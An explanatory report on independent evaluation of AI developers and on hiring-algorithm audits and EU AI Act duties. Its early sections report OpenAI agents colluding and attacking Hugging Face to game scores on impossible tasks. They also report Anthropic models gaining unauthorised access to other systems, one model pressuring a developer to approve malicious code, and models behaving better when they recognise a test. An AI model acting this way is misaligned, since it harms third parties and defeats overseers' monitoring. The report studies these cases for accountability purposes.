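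Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

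About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, which the test included by mistake, and these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway.

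The counts are more reliable than the conclusions about motive, because a chain of thought may leave out or misrepresent the real reasons for an action. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigation found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but this finding is the most vulnerable to the model's bias, because a lenient analyst would miss evidence of deception.

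OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would have made participation in the attack look more common than it was. After the researchers objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the shared messages, whether or not they had attacked anyone. As a check, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 can support that figure with 95% confidence only if they traced at least 99 of the messages.

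OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. The agreed period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, listed other questions outside the agreement, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its response was adequate. OpenAI had also deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, so the researchers could describe what the agents did but could not run experiments to test whether the same model would do it again in other circumstances.

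Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. One argued that no other industry would use the word for a report that the company under investigation could redact, when the company could also refuse to invite the investigators back. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, so the company's influence did not produce a whitewash. Its control over the questions is a bigger problem than its control over the wording, because readers cannot account for what nobody was allowed to look for.

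### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, concluded that the risk of the company's own models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. It argued that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

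In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's risk assessment as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

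If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, that argument holds only until the company builds a stronger model. Good alignment training or reliable monitoring might carry over to the next model, but METR found those parts of the case less convincing.

Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version of its report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to the underlying data, and describes its review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer working this way can find a weak argument but not an incident that the company itself has missed.

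Preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, improved Anthropic's own monitoring before METR had read any of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

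### More access and more redactions

On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

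In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version of its report, where it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate but misleading, and only someone who had seen both versions could point that out.

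METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The table compares the terms of METR's three pieces of work.

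| | OpenAI's agents, August | Anthropic's misalignment risk, 20 October | Anthropic's research speed, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Transcripts, messages and staff | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Company's rights | Could redact non-public information | Could redact anything or veto publication | Could redact non-public information |
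| What the company removed | Some details, with the important cases noted in the report | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with the strictest terms had no redactions, probably because METR had seen so little secret information. With more access, METR could reach better conclusions but publish a smaller share of the evidence for them, so readers would have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

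Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away.

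METR must also keep the companies' secrets safe. An evaluator that holds confidential material from several rival developers will be an attractive target. In August, METR (2026) reported that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, had tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, raises a different objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against established rules. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence to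 be public so that researchers can develop such standards, which would be very hard to do from redacted reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

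OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. It did not link the firings to METR or to the incident, and it denied that they were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

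The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had granted her that access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

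Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence of the alleged violations and the three former employees have their own reputations to defend. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss individual cases in public. But other employees will draw conclusions from what they can see. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

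Even if OpenAI was justified, that fear would make outside evaluation less reliable. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data and to supply more when something was missing. An employee who is unsure what they are allowed to share will answer narrowly and volunteer nothing, so the evaluator may never find out what to ask for.

Whistleblower laws only partly protect these employees. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, covers safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. That list does not include private evaluators, and an employee who answers METR's routine questions may not be reporting a danger.

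A written agreement between the company and the evaluator would probably help more. It could specify what the company's contact may share and name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, so that the company does not later treat a misjudgement as misconduct. If the company wanted to dismiss the contact, it could give its reasons in writing and show the evidence to someone outside the chain of command, such as an independent board member. This would also protect the company, which could answer an accusation of retaliation without publishing confidential details.

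### Levels of assurance

The term "independently evaluated" can describe anything from an outsider reading one document to six people working inside the company for months. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a report from the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such cases. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside evaluators already do. Each higher level gives auditors more access and requires less trust in what the company tells them. Level 4 would involve continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception, which might be enough to support a treaty between countries. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

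The Hugging Face investigation seems closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. OpenAI set the dates, selected the transcripts and attested that they were unredacted. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Evaluators with employee-like access should be able to look for records that nobody selected for them, which is an improvement even if the company can still end the arrangement.

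Readers could use a level to judge how much to trust a clean result. It would not settle Cotra's objection, because auditors with complete access to a company can still lack a reliable way to measure misalignment. A developer could also buy the cheapest audit and advertise itself as "audited" without mentioning the level.

Voluntary audits can also put companies that disclose their faults at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company which documents its systems' faults shows regulators, competitors and people who might sue it where it is weak, while a rival that discloses little avoids that risk. Buyers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, so they don't pay more for care. The researchers propose independent certification to make the difference visible. Certifying frontier models would still require the agreed standards that Cotra thinks are missing.

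### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) classifies auditors by the access they typically have. Internal teams can examine the model and its training. Trusted outside auditors get partial access, while academics, civil society groups and ordinary users can only enter inputs and study the outputs.

Even this limited testing can be risky for the tester. To check whether a chatbot will explain how to commit fraud, a researcher has to ask it, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for a legal promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical promise not to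 suspend their accounts for doing so. Because a company might approve only friendly researchers, the paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies.

A good-faith test can look just like an attack, so a company that exempts anyone who claims to be a researcher will also exempt some criminals. Some form of registration therefore seems unavoidable, but it would exclude people like the ChatGPT users who noticed the sycophantic update in 2025 without setting out to test anything. A law would be harder to withdraw than a voluntary promise, which lasts only as long as the company's policy. Neither would give researchers access to transcripts of a company's internal agents, so these researchers would complement evaluators like METR but could not replace them.

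### Models that recognise a test

More capable models are better at detecting when someone is testing them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its August report and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Newer models behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated.

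An invented example shows why the test results alone can't settle this. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, recognises a share r of tests as tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If its behaviour is otherwise the same, the rate of misbehaviour in tests will be:

measured rate = m × (1 − r)

A model that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in 1% of tests. A model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and recognises no tests will have the same test result. Over 1,000 real tasks, the first would misbehave about 50 times and the second about 10 times, so evaluators could easily distinguish them using records of actual use.

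Models can also behave worse when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being scored, and they took extreme measures to influence the score. The same models might have caused no trouble on solvable tasks with no score at stake. A test can therefore overstate the danger of ordinary use as well as understate it.

Records of real use deserve extra weight for this reason, but only if someone finds the incidents in them. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look, far more than people could read, so the company used its own model, Claude, to review them. If Claude misses some kinds of misconduct, the records will make the agents look safer than they are. Evaluators with access to both kinds of evidence could read a random sample of transcripts themselves, estimate how much the automated search misses, and then check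 whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in real use.

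## New York City requires outside audits of hiring software

METR can examine frontier AI companies only with their permission, but in New York City, an employer that relies on software to screen job applicants must have an outsider audit it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city council passed this law, Local Law 144, in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

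### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If a recruiter gives the software's score and a work sample equal weight, the law doesn't apply.

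The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city. It applies to screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. An employer that uses software to search a résumé database and invite people to apply needs no audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

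At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or a reasonable accommodation, but the employer doesn't have to offer a different process. A general notice on the careers page is enough, so a candidate may never see it.

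The employer must also publish the date of the latest audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The rules disqualify anyone who has ever helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

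The ban on auditors who have worked with the tool is the only one without a time limit, so a vendor's former employee who never worked with it could audit it a month after leaving. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, so the employer chooses one, or the vendor does and passes the results to its customers. The rules don't say who pays, but whoever commissions the audit normally would. The fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise hardly anyone could do the audits.

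An auditor therefore still has a reason to please the client. Employers have to publish only their most recent audit, so an employer that disliked the result could hire a second auditor before publishing anything. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

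### The impact ratio

The main number in every audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, it is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women for interviews. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. At the men's rate, 160 women would have got interviews instead of 120. If men and women had been equally likely to be selected, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 6 times in 1,000.

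The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. The women may have had less of the experience the job needs, or the tool may penalise career breaks that have no bearing on the work. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It requires an employer to publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, but not to do anything else about it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the employer has to work out what they require.

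The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. If it selected 80% of men and 75% of women, the gap would still be five percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.94.

In a small group, selecting one more person can change the ratio substantially. The city's rules include a sample audit in which a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unstable ratios, but the smallest groups often have no ratio reported.

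Some tools only score candidates. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. This ratio can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 140 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

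### Pooled data

An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. The figures from the example above could have come from two companies:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
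| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 300 (6.7%) | 0.33 |
| Pooled audit | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 0.75 |

Both companies could publish the pooled 0.75, which makes Employer A look worse than it is and Employer B much better.

Pooling results across jobs can also hide a problem entirely. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the applicants had played online games that the company pymetrics used to assess traits such as willingness to take risks. Across all the jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found that in 10.6% of those with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants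 was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black people's applications were for positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants.

Bana explained the pattern with the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The study's data are older than the audits, and only 40% of the applicants stated their race, but the study is still strong evidence that an overall ratio is a poor guide to any one job.

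### What published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

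In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

In the example with 800 women, suppose the tool also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 120/900, or 13.3%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 220/900, or 24.4%. With the men's rate at 20%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.22. By this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The researchers acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group.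 When they assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers without enough data of their own may use test data, and 16% of the reports used it. The city has set no standards for such data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results don't show how the tool treats real people.

### Accuracy, age, disability and recruiters' decisions

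The city doesn't require auditors to measure a tool's accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. Testers of facial recognition can compare error rates between groups because they know who walked past the camera, but nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer could still check whether the people it hired with high scores perform better than those with lower scores.

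Job relevance is also missing, though it is central to US discrimination law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces that law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. In the example, a ratio of 0.75 might be defensible if the tool measured a skill the job needs, while a ratio of 0.85 might not be if the tool measured how quickly people play a game.

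The audit doesn't have to cover anything beyond sex, race and ethnicity, and nearly every auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample covered only those categories. A tool could therefore have excellent impact ratios even if it rejected everyone over 50 or everyone who used a screen reader.

The auditor also does not have to observe what recruiters do with the output. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, from the wording of searches to the employers' final choices. It found five disparities, which came from steps such as the keywords that staff chose and the shortlists they drew up by hand. These disparities did not appear in the overall hiring rates for men and women, so an audit of the kind New York requires would have found nothing wrong.

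### Why so few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job seeker would, recording what each had posted and how easy it was to find. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it without giving it enough weight for the law to apply. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

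The loophole could also distort the published results. In the reports that the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. The tools may be mostly fair, but an employer that expects a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that its recruiters don't rely much on the score, and nobody outside the company would know.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

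In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

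The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would only partly solve the problem, because applicants who never got a notice don't know that software rejected them.

The city took the names of all 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so it was checking those that had made at least some effort to comply. The department told the Comptroller it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly checked employers that had not published an audit, where such evidence was most likely to be.

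The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose experts it had seldom used. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

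The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)). The extra staff could look for employers that use these tools without publishing anything, but it is not yet clear that they will. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend Local Law 144.

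### The case for the law

Despite these faults, the law has achieved things that voluntary testing has not. It legally defines an independent auditor, which gives outsiders a basis for challenging a particular auditor. It also created a market for audits, in which Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations. And it produced a public record that includes bad results, whereas the companies in Singapore's pilot could keep their failures confidential. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. (The 96% figure from the student study counts individual ratios, and a single audit contains many.) A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can now sometimes start from a published ratio, and researchers could find the audits' flaws only because employers had to publish them.

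Several of the faults would be fairly easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all audits on one public website. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. To find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, the city would also have to make employers declare what screening software they use and explain why they think the law doesn't cover it.

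Connecticut drew on New York City's law for rules that take effect in October 2027, but it requires employers only to notify people about the tools, not to audit them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers there may still choose to test for bias, because courts can consider the evidence in a discrimination suit.

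## What EU and US government rules ask of those who run AI systems

New York's law covers one kind of software in one city. Two broader sets of rules give duties to organisations that run AI systems. A memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test their systems. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many kinds of AI in companies and public bodies across the EU, and mostly requires operators to monitor their systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed that duty to December 2027 or later.

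### Who has duties under the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "operator" to include providers (usually the developers), product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority" other than for personal purposes (SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the definition).

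Most of the deployer's duties concern "high-risk" systems, of which there are two kinds. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Annex I lists products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The parcel company's chatbot would normally fall under neither annex.

### What a deployer must do

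The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use a high-risk system according to the developer's instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

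If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the regulator and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data, and banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

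Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to run a formal test. The developer's instructions largely determine what the deployer watches. If the developer tells a benefits office to check that the software is online and to read the complaints, the office can comply without ever comparing the system's recommendations with the right answers. Relying on the instructions is reasonable for a small organisation with no AI specialists, since the developer knows best where its system is likely to fail, but the developer also has little reason to ask for a measurement that could embarrass it.

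*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act, gives deployers clearer legal permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The permission could prevent the problem that weakened many of New York's audits, which lacked race data for a large share of applicants. However, it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, whereas British police forces have had such an obligation since the Bridges judgment.

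Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* summarises, and to some companies, including banks that score borrowers. They must describe who will be affected, what harm those people might suffer and what the organisation will do if it happens. They can do all this without running the software. The omnibus lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and it requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to produce a template questionnaire. That will save work, but a deployer could complete the questionnaire without learning anything new about the system.

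### What the developer must do

Developers have to look for problems more actively. Article 72 requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Some of the data will come from deployers.

The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents, meaning deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system is linked, or reasonably likely to be linked, to the incident. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries.

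The developer must then investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule is useful because a developer could otherwise update the software within hours and leave nobody able to reproduce the failure.

If a sepsis alert counts as a medical device, its developer reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, and reports harm to patients under the EU's medical device rules. Article 73 does not cover driverless cars, because vehicles have their own legislation.

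### A fault in a benefits system

Suppose a city's benefits office uses software it bought to recommend who should get help with rent. After an update, the software starts counting lump-sum back payments of disability benefit as regular monthly income, and each month it wrongly recommends refusing 40 disabled applicants. The office's 20 caseworkers handle 2,000 applications a month, so each sees about two of these cases among 100 applications.

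The table shows how the Act will apply to the fault once all its duties are in effect. The 24-hour limit comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| Step | What the rules require | How information can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker sees a wrong recommendation | Trained people with authority to overrule the software | The caseworker corrects the case and nobody counts the corrections |
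| The office looks for a pattern | Monitoring according to the instructions, and logs for at least six months | The instructions don't mention corrections, or the developer holds the logs |
| The office tells the developer | Notice within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident | The office treats the fault as an ordinary bug |
| The developer investigates | A report to the regulator within 15 days | The developer blames the way staff entered the payments |
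| The regulator responds | Measures within seven days, and notice to the Commission and to bodies that protect fundamental rights | Regulators in other countries don't hear about it, because the draft barely sketches an alert system |

Caseworkers would probably not pass on most of the information. Two odd recommendations in 100 look like ordinary mistakes, and a caseworker who trusts the software may not notice them. Article 26 requires the office to give its staff authority to overrule the software, but not to record how often they do so. If the office kept a list of corrections with a reason for each, the list could have up to 40 similar entries after one month.

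Even if the office finds the pattern, the fault may not count as a serious incident. It would probably have to qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, because losing help with the rent is not in itself a death or a serious injury. The draft guidance counts only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", so that trivial reports don't overwhelm regulators. Forty refusals a month in one city may not seem large-scale. If 50 cities used the same software in the same way, the total would be 2,000 a month, but each city would see only its own cases. Only the developer is likely to receive reports from all of them.

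The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. If caseworkers had entered the arrears in the wrong box, the developer could argue that the software was not at fault. The office could reply that many people make this mistake, so the developer should have foreseen it. That is a good argument because the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the developer makes the first judgement about the cause.

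The duty to suspend use protects applicants, but it would require this office to decide 2,000 applications a month by hand. A manager who would have to find the staff for that has a strong incentive to conclude that the evidence of a risk is still too weak.

Once the office has identified a serious incident, the limits allow at most 23 days before the regulator acts: one for the office, 15 for the developer and seven for the regulator. The regulator could hear of it much sooner, because the office also has to inform it directly. But none of these periods begins until somebody recognises the incident. If that takes six months, the software will have recommended 240 wrongful refusals, and the office may be about to delete the earliest logs.

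The draft also requires the deployer to take over the developer's duties, including investigating the incident, if the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours. A deployer such as a benefits office could report what it had seen, but it would struggle to investigate software it can't look inside.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of the duties for the uses in Annex III. The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators. Many older sources give the original date, as do some recent ones, such as Papakonstantinou and colleagues' July 2026 paper.

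| Rule | Who must follow it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Developers and deployers | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to find bias (Article 4a) | Developers and deployers | Since July 2026 |
| Monitoring plans and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Developers | Since August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
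| Oversight, monitoring, logs and suspension (Article 26) | Deployers | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
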